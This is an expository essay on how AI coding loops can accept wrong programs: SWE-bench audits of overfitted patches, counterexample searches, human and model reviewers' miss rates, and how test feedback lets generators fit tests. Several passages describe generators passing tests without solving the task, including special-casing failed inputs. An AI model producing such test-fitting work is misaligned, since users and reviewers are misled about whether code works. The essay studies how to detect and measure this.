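Researchers in automatic program repair encountered this problem around 2015. They used the term *overfitted patch* for a patch that passed its tests but didn't fix the program properly. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2015. Qi and colleagues reran patches that earlier systems had reported as successes, and found some that passed the tests but broke the program's functions. In one case, the program under repair also helped to run its own tests. Smith and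 colleagues judged patches with separate tests and found overfitting even in patches written by novice programmers. Long and Rinard found that, among patches that passed, wrong ones outnumbered right ones by orders of magnitude, so p/(p + f) was tiny. Giving their systems more possible patches could even reduce the number of correct repairs, because the systems stopped at an early patch that passed.

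Several audits have since examined SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 human-checked tasks. They include *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), an audit by Yu and colleagues, and *SWE-Proof* (2026). All three started with patches that the benchmark had already scored.

| Audit | Patches | Additional check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 accepted patches from three tools | All the developers' tests | 7.8% failed |
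| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Search for differences from the developers' patch | 29.6% behaved differently |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 accepted patches from 30 agents | New tests written by a model | 19.8% failed |
| *SWE-Proof* | Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 tasks | Search for differences from the developers' patch | Score fell from 85.0% to 58.2% |

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own patch. Running the other test files exposed 68 patches that had broken existing functions.

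A difference from the developers' patch is weaker evidence that a patch is wrong, because two correct programs can behave differently where the specification leaves a choice. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51, largely because the task descriptions were too vague. If those proportions hold for all 260, between about 11 and 31 percent of the 877 accepted patches were wrong, depending on how many of the undecided ones were wrong.

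In one clear case, a geometry program gave an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The accepted patch switched off the check in the situation described in the report. This stopped the error, but the program then also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. The developers had instead corrected the check. A test that supplied an imaginary coordinate exposed the difference between the two fixes, but the benchmark had no such test.

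Yu and colleagues' figure depends on the quality of their new tests. They inspected the tests for all 500 tasks, found that 53 tasks had tests requiring details specific to the developers' patch, and corrected or removed those tests before counting. With the 53 tasks excluded, the new tests would still reject 1,683 patches, or 15 percent. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others. In one task, 25 patches sent a password to another program without converting it to text. All 25 passed the original test because it used only a text password.

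The audits also suggest that stronger systems still get wrong patches accepted. The top agent in Yu and colleagues' ranking fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and from first place to fifth, so a high score doesn't guarantee a low share of wrong patches. Claude Opus 4.8 is much newer than the tools that Wang and colleagues studied, yet at least 31 percent of its accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' on some input. That is close to the earlier 29.6 percent, but the searches were different, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether models have improved.

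#### Harder tasks and stricter tests

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks than SWE-bench Verified, but when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The essay *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reviews 100 Pro tasks with Claude's help, describes one that asks for code to let users register without an email address. The tests always provide an address, so they never check the new feature.

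In another task from that review, the tests require "is not one of" to return false for a value that isn't in the list. A correct program fails these tests, so p is zero for this task and every program that passes is wrong.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates how common weak tests are in SWE-bench Pro. Human-supervised agents chose poor coverage as the main fault in 4.1 percent of tasks, and experienced software engineers chose it in 9.4 percent. Both groups also found tests that were too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier audit, in which reviewers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently. In 35.5 percent of them, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8 percent they checked features that the task hadn't mentioned. One test required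 a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't name. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had struggled with, these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

The share of wrong programs that pass depends on the generator as well as the tests. Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, a rival to the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, had a language model judge patches from ten model configurations. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro accepted wrong patches 8.5 percent of the time and DeepSWE 0.3 percent. But *Veritas* (2026) reports that 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks gave full marks to the developers' patch after the auditors had removed one part of it. Both results can be true because Datacurve measured mistakes that models made in practice, while the Veritas auditors constructed patches to expose weak tests.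 A weakness in the tests may do no harm until a new generator, or feedback from those same tests, starts to produce wrong programs that the tests miss.

### Searching for new counterexamples

The formula suggests a remedy, which is to reduce f by adding a second loop that tries to refute each program the first one would accept:

1. When a candidate passes all the stored tests, give its code and those tests to a searcher, which can be a second language model or a conventional testing tool.
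2. The searcher proposes new inputs on which the candidate might fail.
3. A trusted source supplies the correct output for each input.
4. If the candidate gives a different output, store the input and correct output as a new test and return to the first loop.
5. Accept the candidate only if the searcher has used up its budget without finding a fault.

For the hard tasks above, with p at 0.01 and f at 0.02, only a third of accepted programs are right. If the searcher catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, f falls to 0.004 and the share of accepted programs that are right rises to 71 percent. If it also rejects 20 percent of the right ones, the share drops to 67 percent. A searcher that rejects right and wrong programs equally often leaves the share unchanged and makes the loop accept fewer programs.

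The search for counterexamples has to run again for every new candidate, because the latest repair may fit only the counterexample that prompted it. A search that finds none bounds the failure rate only if the inputs were random.

One way to direct the search is to add faults to the program on purpose. Yu and colleagues asked a model to write patches that passed all the existing tests but contained a subtle fault. Three models then voted on whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' patch. If a patch that wasn't equivalent passed, the system wrote a new test to reject it. If an equivalent patch failed, the system relaxed the test that rejected it, which reduced false alarms.

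Adding tests against faulty patches worked better than adding tests to run more of the code. The first new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding tests against the faulty patches raised it to 251. A test can run a line without checking its result, but it can reject a faulty program only by checking something that the fault affects.

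The simplest form of the same idea needs no second model. Before accepting a program, the loop removes or alters one part at a time and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, either that part is unnecessary or the tests don't check it.

### Network verifiers that keep generating tests

Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026) built a second loop of this kind in *Self-evolving network verifiers*. A network verifier is a program that predicts how a network's routers will direct traffic, for example after any one link fails. It relies on a mathematical model of the routers' behaviour, which experts usually write by hand and must update whenever the routers' software changes. In the new system, a language model extends this mathematical model.

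A coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, started with a verifier of about 3,000 lines that used an SMT solver, and added support for one feature at a time. Each test scenario consisted of a network configuration and one set of conditions, such as a failed link. A trusted source computed the routes for each scenario. The source was Batfish, a network simulator, for two features and real router software running on emulated machines for the third.

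For each scenario, the solver first checked that the verifier's model allowed the routes the trusted source had computed. It then looked for any other routes the model allowed, since there should be none for these networks. If either check failed, the coding agent received the scenario, the failed check and the correct routes. After each change, the system reran every stored scenario.

A second agent, always running on Opus 4.8, read the new code and the existing tests and proposed scenarios the tests didn't cover. The run ended only when the code passed all the tests and this agent had no more scenarios to propose.

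| Feature added | Model writing the code | Tests at the start | Tests at the end | Rounds | Rounds with new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks divided into areas (OSPF) | Opus 4.8 | 316 | 544 | 7 | 3 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 316 | 648 | 9 | 1 |
| Routers that pass on routes for others (route reflection) | Opus 4.8 | 484 | 600 | 5 | 1 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 484 | 600 | 4 | 0 |
| Private networks on shared equipment (L3VPN) | Opus 4.8 | 508 | 596 | 13 | 3 |
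| | Sonnet 5 | 508 | 582 | 11 | 2 |

All six runs ended with a verifier that passed every test, and each cost between $19 and $42. In five of them, the second agent found faults after the code had passed the original tests, so a loop that stopped at the first full pass would have accepted a wrong program. Protogeros and colleagues write that the second agent found such faults in every run, but their table lists no failing round for Sonnet on route reflection.

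One of these faults arose because the coding agents followed the published standard. When several routes are equally good, routers apply a list of tie-breaking rules in order, and the standard puts two of those rules in the opposite order from the simulator. Tests rarely depend on a rule far down the list, because the routes have to tie on every rule before it. The second agent constructed tests that did, and the coding agents then changed the order.

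Here the simulator's behavior counts as correct even where it departs from the standard, because the aim is to predict what routers actually do. This works only if the simulator matches the routers. If Batfish implements a rule incorrectly, the loop will reproduce the error and more tests will only confirm it, much as AutoCedar proved policies against targets that were wrong.

A program can also fail a requirement that the trusted source doesn't check. The two verifiers for networks divided into areas gave the same answers, but at 18 routers Sonnet's verifier took 0.16 seconds to answer a query that Opus's couldn't finish in 20 minutes. After being told that the code should also work on larger networks and given a simple measure of formula size, Opus reduced the time to 0.4 seconds in two more rounds.

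Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that the second agent can run out of ideas while counterexamples still exist, and that nobody knows how large this gap is. They don't report results on a separate set of scenarios that neither agent influenced, which would have better indicated how many faults remained. In half of the runs, the same model wrote the code and the new tests, so a misunderstanding could affect both. The loop also needs a capable generator, as it failed on all three features when the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote the code.

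### How well models construct counterexamples

A searcher is useful only if it can find faults that the existing tests miss. Wu and colleagues' SWEPatchTest benchmark runs model-written tests on many patches for each of 619 tasks. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the original program and passed on the developers' patch in 59.29 percent of tasks. They also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong in only 9.21 percent of tasks.

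The second figure may understate the tests' accuracy, because a single misjudged patch counts as failure for the whole task. If a set of tests classified each patch correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, it would classify 20 patches without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. The labels also come from the benchmarks' official tests, so if a wrong patch has passed those tests, a new test that correctly rejects it counts as mistaken. Still, it is clear that a test that detects the original bug often fails to detect a bad repair of it.

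Models do better when they can compare the candidate with a correct program. Wang and colleagues gave the small model GPT-4o-mini both the accepted patch and the developers' patch, and asked for a test that passed on one and failed on the other. On a subset of 133 accepted patches, it found such a test for 56. Two general test generators found none, but the comparison is weak because one produced tests for only three patches and the other for 40.

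Searches without a language model can also do well if they have a correct program to compare with. In a study of Java patches that Wu and colleagues review, randomly generated tests exposed 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. The tests also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of these were wrong and six were false alarms.

Stricter filtering can reject most of the correct programs. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that used model-written tests to select patches for SWE-bench tasks. Of the selected patches, 47.8 percent were correct, but the tests rejected 80 percent of the correct patches. A loop with a filter like this would need many more attempts to accept a correct program.

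#### Who supplies the correct output

An input is a counterexample only if someone knows what the program should have done with it. Wang and colleagues found inputs on which the two patches behaved differently in all 77 cases they inspected, but in 51 they couldn't tell whether the accepted patch was wrong. For tasks like these, a better search would mostly find more inputs for which the correct behavior is unknown.

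If there is no reference program, the old version of the program can show which behaviour to preserve, but tests copied from that behaviour may also preserve the bug. A language model can work out a test's expected output from the task description, as in Ahmed and colleagues' study, but if the same model wrote the program, the test may contain the same misreading of the task.

A checker can recognize some faults, such as a crash or an illegal use of memory, without knowing the correct output. Wu and colleagues review Opad, a tool that looked for these faults and rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches. But when its developers added it to a repair system, the system correctly repaired only one more bug. Rejecting bad patches improves the quality of what the loop accepts, but the generator still has to produce a good one. A crash can also come from a fault that existed before the patch.

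If the sources disagree or the specification doesn't settle the answer, the loop should record the input as an open question and store it as a test only after someone who knows what the program is for has answered it.

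## Human reviewers as checkers

Someone who knows what a program is for can settle questions that tests and reference programs leave open. A reviewer may notice that a function solves the wrong problem, or that nobody will be able to maintain it, even if it passes every test. But reviewers also break more of the assumptions behind the convergence proof than a test suite does:

| What reviewers do | Assumption it breaks | Effect on the loop |
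|---|---|---|
| Judge unstated intent, such as readability | Candidates fit all stored counterexamples | The loop can't rerun an objection like "too verbose", so the fault may come back |
| Miss faults | The checker is complete | The loop can accept a wrong program |
| Tire | The checker is complete | Later candidates may get a weaker check than earlier ones |
| Object to correct behaviour | The checker's answers are correct | A stored objection can exclude every correct program |
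| Answer the same question differently on different days | The checker's answers are correct | Stored answers can contradict each other, leaving no program that fits them all |
| Change their minds about what they want | The specification is fixed, which the proof takes for granted | Old counterexamples can exclude programs that are now correct |

### How many faults reviewers find

In experiments with planted faults, reviewers typically find about half. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed Java code for an online shop. The code contained two bugs, which the instructions didn't mention. One left a group of customers out of a discount rule, and the other charged British customers the wrong shipping cost. The discount bug was found by 52 reviewers and the shipping bug by 50, while 30 found neither. These figures exclude people who left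 no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the task.

The order of the files mattered too. When the file with the discount bug came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 percent) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it came last. The difference for the shipping bug was smaller and could be due to chance. Most participants didn't think the order had affected them. Attention may fade during a review, though the experiment didn't measure tiredness. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) says the inspection method IBM published in 1976 limits meetings to two hours to prevent exhaustion. A loop that sends one person many candidates in a day should at least change the order of the files between rounds.

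Other experiments give similar detection rates. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers found a median of 50 percent of the planted issues. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) reports 43 percent for reviewers without a checklist and 35 percent for those with one, and cites an average of 57 percent for formal inspections. The rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers plant, so none of these figures applies directly to another project.

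Reviewers may look longer at code they believe a language model wrote, without necessarily finding more faults. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. Human programmers wrote all of it, but some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool. The label made people look at complex passages up to 60 percent longer, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The study didn't measure how many faults they found.

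Some faults are almost impossible to spot by reading code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. A reviewer can't see running time in the code, so a loop with a speed requirement should give the reviewer a measurement to repeat.

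### Why repeated looks add less than expected

Repeated reviews catch fewer faults than they would if each review were independent, because some faults are much harder to spot than others. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of faults on average, about the best rate for the discount bug. With independent reviews, all three would miss a fault in 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, of cases. But a fault that has escaped two reviews is probably one of the hard ones, so the third is likely to miss it as well.

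Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, prove that assuming independence is always too optimistic unless all faults are equally hard to find. If θ is the chance that one look misses a particular fault, the chance that two looks both miss a randomly chosen fault is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The assumption of independence leaves out the variance. In every row below, a single look catches 60 percent of faults on average:

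| Faults | Missed by three looks |
|---|---|
| All equally hard | 6.4% |
| Half caught 95% of the time, half caught 25% of the time | 21.1% |
| 60% always caught, 40% never caught | 40.0% |

Even these figures hold only if reviewers read the code afresh each time. A reviewer who remembers approving a function will probably read it less carefully when it comes up again.

Adding a different method can help more than having the same reviewer look again. Suppose a testing tool misses 5 percent of the faults that the reviewer in the middle row finds hard and 75 percent of the ones the reviewer finds easy, the reverse of the reviewer's own rates. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.75, or 3.75 percent, of faults, while two looks by the reviewer miss 28 percent. Littlewood and colleagues show that two methods with opposite weaknesses can miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent.

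The chance of a false acceptance falls with repeated looks at the same candidate and rises with the number of wrong candidates. If the generator submits three wrong programs and the reviewer looks at each one once, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, assuming the programs' faults are unrelated. Three looks at each program would reduce this to 18 percent if the looks were independent, but only to 51 percent with the mixture in the middle row.

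### When reviewers reject good programs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, problems the tests couldn't detect.

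The adjustment is based on 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers, who didn't know where any patch came from, accepted only 68 percent of these. Some of the rejections were probably false alarms. Others may have come from differences between maintainers or from standards that had changed since the merge. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. On average, they rated the human patches 90 percent of the way to acceptable, so many of the disagreements were probably about details.

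METR divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. This assumes maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the same raw rate would mean only about 41 percent of the patches were good. The study also gave the models one attempt each, without feedback, so it doesn't show how many patches these reviewers would eventually accept in a loop.

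Reviewers can also reject a program because of who or what wrote it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between patches for security flaws. Participants tended to abandon their first choice when they learned that a language model had written it, regardless of the patch's technical merit. Hiding the origin of each candidate, as METR did, avoids this bias.

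A rejection without a reason is poor evidence of a fault. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Only 35.7 percent of the rejected pull requests from AI agents reflected a clear failure by the agent.

### How one objection can exclude every correct program

A mistaken objection can do the same damage as a wrong test. Suppose the generator proposes the correct limits in the parcel example, 4 and 9 kg, but the reviewer misremembers the rule and says a 9 kg parcel should be large. If the loop stores this answer permanently, the answer excludes the only correct pair. The generator may then propose 4 and 8 kg, which the reviewer accepts because this pair fits the mistaken rule.

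If a colleague later says that 9 kg is medium, the two stored answers contradict each other and the loop stalls, but someone now has a reason to look at them.

False alarms are much less harmful when they are temporary. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct program 32 percent of the time, independently each time, the program needs an average of only 1.5 submissions to be accepted. A permanent objection can keep it out forever. The loop can limit the damage by rechecking objections:

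1. Record each objection as a specific input with an expected output and a reason, and treat it as provisional.
2. Show the input to someone else, without the candidate or the first answer. If nobody else is available, ask the same person on another day.
3. If the two answers agree, store the objection as a test. If they differ, consult the written rule or the person responsible for it.
4. If no candidate fits all the tests, or many different candidates fail the same one, recheck those tests before asking for more programs.
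5. After withdrawing an objection, run the remaining tests on all the saved candidates, because the loop may already have rejected a correct one.

If 5 percent of objections are wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among ten stored objections is 40 percent. If a second person independently confirms only 5 percent of the mistaken ones, the chance falls to about 2.5 percent. Two people who learned the same wrong rule will confirm each other's mistakes, so checking objections against the written rule is better than asking a third person.

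Objections that can't be turned into tests, such as complaints about readability, should go in a written list that the reviewer sees again in the next round. The reviewer should be free to withdraw any objection on it.

### When the specification changes

A reviewer may discover a new requirement only after seeing a program that lacks it. If the requirement covers cases that nobody had considered, the stored answers remain valid. But if the company raises the limit for medium parcels from 9 to 12 kg, the correct answers for 10, 11 and 12 kg change from "large" to "medium". A stored test for any of these weights now rejects the correct program.

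The inputs are still useful, so the loop should keep them and collect new outputs. Recording the specification version for each answer helps. Someone also has to decide whether a reversed answer corrects a mistake or changes the rule, because a changed rule can affect many other stored answers.

Each change also restarts the elimination argument, since a program the loop has excluded may now be correct. If the rule changes every five rounds and the loop needs eight to find a correct program, the loop will never converge. Agreeing to hold changes until the loop has finished avoids this, but the loop will then sometimes build a program that nobody wants any more. Standards can also change more gradually, and METR expects that maintainers' standards may shift substantially as agents write and review more code.

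### Where to spend a reviewer's time

Reviewing whole programs is only one way to use a person's limited attention:

| Task | What the answer covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review a whole program | Anything the reviewer notices in this candidate | The work starts again with each new candidate |
| Give the correct output for one input | That input, for all later candidates | Complicated inputs lead to mistakes |
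| Choose between described behaviours | A whole class of inputs, for all later candidates | A wrong choice can exclude the correct program |
| Approve a piece of the specification | All later candidates | A mistake affects every candidate |

Interactive synthesis relies on the second and third tasks. Socrates, the system in *Choose, Don't Label*, starts with programs that fit a user's first examples and looks for a question that distinguishes between them. Suppose a user wants to blur every face in a photo collection except Alice's. One edited photo may also fit a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling. Socrates describes an imaginary photo of Alice and two other people and lets the user choose which faces should stay sharp. A crowded photo could also distinguish between the two programs, but marking each face is slow and easy to get wrong.

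A good question eliminates many programs whatever the answer. Socrates measures this as

1 − (programs left by the least useful answer) / (all remaining programs)

If a question's possible answers would leave 5, 4 and 3 of 12 programs, its value is 1 − 5/12, or 58 percent. Socrates also gives priority to questions with simpler conditions.

In a user study, 18 computer science students answered both kinds of question:

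| Domain | Correct: single inputs | Correct: multiple choice | Seconds: single inputs | Seconds: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 86.7% | 93.8% | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Nested data (JSON) | 54.1% | 77.8% | 70.5 | 59.9 |
| Image editing | 57.9% | 88.2% | 38.6 | 45.5 |
| Image search | 57.8% | 92.3% | 21.2 | 25.6 |
| Overall | 64.1% | 88.5% | 55.9 | 48.2 |

Guessing explains little of the difference in accuracy. If participants guessed among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 88.5 percent would mean they knew about 85 percent of the answers. The time saved was statistically significant only for tables, where participants otherwise had to type out the result.

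In a separate experiment, Socrates found the intended program for all 157 tasks with a simulated user who answered every question correctly. Real users make mistakes, and the chance of at least one grows with each question. The threshold example took three questions to isolate one program. If each answer is right 88.5 percent of the time, independently, all three are right 69 percent of the time. At 64.1 percent accuracy per answer, that falls to 26 percent. Socrates discards every program that conflicts with an answer, so a wrong answer can eliminate the intended program. Important answers therefore need the same recheck as objections.

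A question that eliminates many programs may still be hard for a person to answer. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) chooses inputs by how much information the user's answer is expected to provide, but leaves the effect on users' confidence and mental effort to future research. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) divides a task into steps to make it easier for users, since many of them aren't programmers. In *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching* (2019), the user only has to accept or reject small refinements to a partial program.

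Approving pieces of the specification before generation, as in AutoCedar, can save the most work because one decision applies to every candidate. But specifications are hard to review. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) gave nine teams a requirements document with planted faults and found a low detection rate. Combining separate teams' findings improved detection. Porter and colleagues describe another remedy, in which reviewers answer questions that require careful study of the document. For a parcel rule, "What happens at exactly 9 kg?" is a better question than "Is this rule correct?"

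If time is short, it makes sense to settle the important rules first, then ask reviewers about behaviours on which the candidate programs disagree. Reviewers can read the whole program last and concentrate on what the tests don't cover.

### Language models as reviewers

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do happen. An approval may therefore not mean that a person has read the code.

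Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude models as reviewers on 90 patches for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. After stricter tests and a check of the labels, the researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the task and run code, but couldn't see the official fix or the stricter tests.

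| Model and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 of 55 (65%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 of 55 (78%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.002 |
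| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | $0.008 |

Even the best setting missed almost half of the wrong patches, but it can still help a loop. On the hard tasks where only a third of accepted programs were right, adding a reviewer with Opus's error rates at high effort would raise that share to about 51 percent.

The true miss rate may be lower, because a model used to check the labels classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing a test of something the task description didn't require. Also, two of the three researchers work for a company whose software includes an AI review step.

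When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time. This avoids contradictory answers, but it also means asking Opus again is unlikely to catch a missed fault. A different model or a testing tool is a better second check.

These results measure agreement with tests, while *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compared a model's judgements with people's on 292 attempts to combine conflicting changes to a program. The model could see the developers' own solution. It accepted none of the attempts that people had judged undesirable, but only 64.6 percent of those they had judged desirable. In a later test, however, it accepted four of five attempts that failed an automatic check of the code's structure. Ordinary software should run such checks before any reviewer sees the program.

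Agreement on one kind of judgement doesn't carry over to another. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) reports high agreement between a model and people on qualities of review comments, such as clarity and politeness, with kappa values from 0.64 to 1.00, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is perfect. Neither the model nor the people judged whether code was correct.

High agreement with a majority can also be misleading. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues for comparing a model's agreement score to how well people agree with each other. Suppose three of five people would accept a program and two would reject it. A model that accepts it gets a perfect score for agreeing with the majority, although two people chosen at random from the five would agree only 40 percent of the time. The score therefore hides an unsettled question about the specification.

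Developers also act on advice from models less often than on advice from people. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those from human reviewers. A loop that turned every AI suggestion into a requirement would impose many changes that developers don't want, although a low adoption rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong.

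Showing people a model's review doesn't necessarily help them review better themselves. In the experiment with 29 developers, some received a GPT-4 review that listed 42 percent of the planted issues on average. These developers found a median of 50 percent, the same as developers working alone, and concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned. Newer models would probably list more of the issues, but people could still neglect the rest of the code. It is safer to let the person review the program first and add the model's comments afterwards.

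## Measuring and reporting what a loop achieves

A test that guided the generator is a poor measure of the program it helped produce. To find out how often a loop's programs are correct, you need tests the loop hasn't used.

### Why a test that gives feedback stops measuring

A program that fails on 10 percent of inputs passes 20 random tests with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so the tests are a fair check on a program written without them. But if the generator receives the inputs that failed, it can add a special case for each one. The program then passes all 20 tests and still fails on almost 10 percent of other inputs.

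Hiding the test inputs from the generator gives only limited protection against accepting a wrong program. Suppose the generator learns only that it has failed, and submits 20 programs that each fail on an independent 10 percent of inputs. The chance that at least one passes all 20 tests is about 93 percent. The loop then accepts a program that passed by chance, even though the generator didn't fit any program to the tests.

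In both cases the accepted program depends on the tests, so 300 passes no longer show that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

### How many tests a reused suite needs

Reusing tests still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. Suppose a tester draws N random tests before the loop starts and runs the same ones in every round. The first candidate can't depend on the tests, and each later candidate depends on them only through the feedback so far. So anyone who knew how the generator would respond to all possible feedback could list, before the tester draws any tests, every program it might propose. (If the generator makes random choices, we can treat them as made in advance.) Let M be the number of programs on that list.

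As with fresh tests, any one program with a failure rate of ε or higher passes all N with probability at most e^(−εN). The chance that any such program on the list passes is at most M times that. Setting M · e^(−εN) equal to δ, the accepted risk of error, gives

N = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The number of tests, N, grows only with the logarithm of M, but M can grow very fast. If a loop tries up to 20 candidates, gets only "failed" as feedback and stops at the first pass, each failure leads to exactly one next program. The list then has 20 entries, so M is 20. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, N is (ln 20 + ln 20) / 0.01, or about 600.

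If the feedback names one failing test, each failure can lead to N different programs. After 19 failures there are about N¹⁹ possibilities, so

N = (19 · ln N + ln 20) / 0.01

which gives about 19,000. Showing the named test's input and expected output barely changes this. The program then depends on the contents of up to 19 tests, but the argument still works for all the others, so about 20 extra tests make up for it.

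| Feedback after each failure, up to 20 candidates | Possible replies | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | 1 | 600 |
| One of ten error types | 10 | 4,700 |
| The number of failing tests, or the name of one | N | 19,000 |
| The full list of failing tests | 2ᴺ − 1 | The argument gives no limit |

These test counts are sufficient against any generator, even one that exploits the tests as cleverly as possible. They don't predict how many tests an ordinary loop needs. A program accepted with fewer tests may still be good, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

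Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves a similar bound for loops that keep whichever program scores best. About 530 test configurations are enough to know a score to within a tenth of its range after ten rounds if the feedback is only whether each candidate beat the best so far. With full-precision measurements as feedback, it takes about 67,000, whereas the benchmark Gallego studied used three configurations.

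Detailed feedback helps the generator find a correct program, but it also makes passing the same tests weaker evidence that the program is correct. Ahmed and colleagues saw both effects in their repair loop, although the numbers are small. When they removed the diagnostic details as well as the test from Claude's prompt, the number of wrong patches gained through repair fell from 14 to 8, and the number of right ones from 8 to 6.

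*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes two ways to keep a guarantee: count everything that refinement could have produced, as above, or make the final decision on fresh tests. The second usually requires fewer tests. A new batch of 600 for each candidate takes at most 12,000 tests in total, however detailed the feedback on earlier batches. If the loop uses other tests for all its feedback, a single batch of 300 is enough to check the final program once. If that program fails, a repaired version needs a new batch.

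### Adaptive data analysis and the Ladder

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) studied analysts who choose each question about a dataset after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if the analyst fixes them in advance, but in proportion to that number if the analyst collects fresh data for each one. Dwork and colleagues found that adding carefully chosen random noise to the answers lets the analyst reuse the data for far more questions. This works for averages but works poorly for counterexamples, because a random error in a counterexample makes it a wrong test.

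Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle had the same problem, because competitors could submit predictions repeatedly and see their score on a fixed set of examples. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how to exploit this without learning anything about the task. A competitor submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By coincidence, each set kept matches the scored examples slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. The combined answers are still right only half the time on new examples. With k submissions and n scored examples, the final score is too high by an amount on the order of √(k/n).

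The proposed remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most submissions then reveal little, so the tree of possible next submissions stays small. For k submissions scored on n held-out examples, the error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), however the competitor chooses what to submit.

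The guarantee assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Much the same probably applies to coding agents that share what they learn from one test suite.

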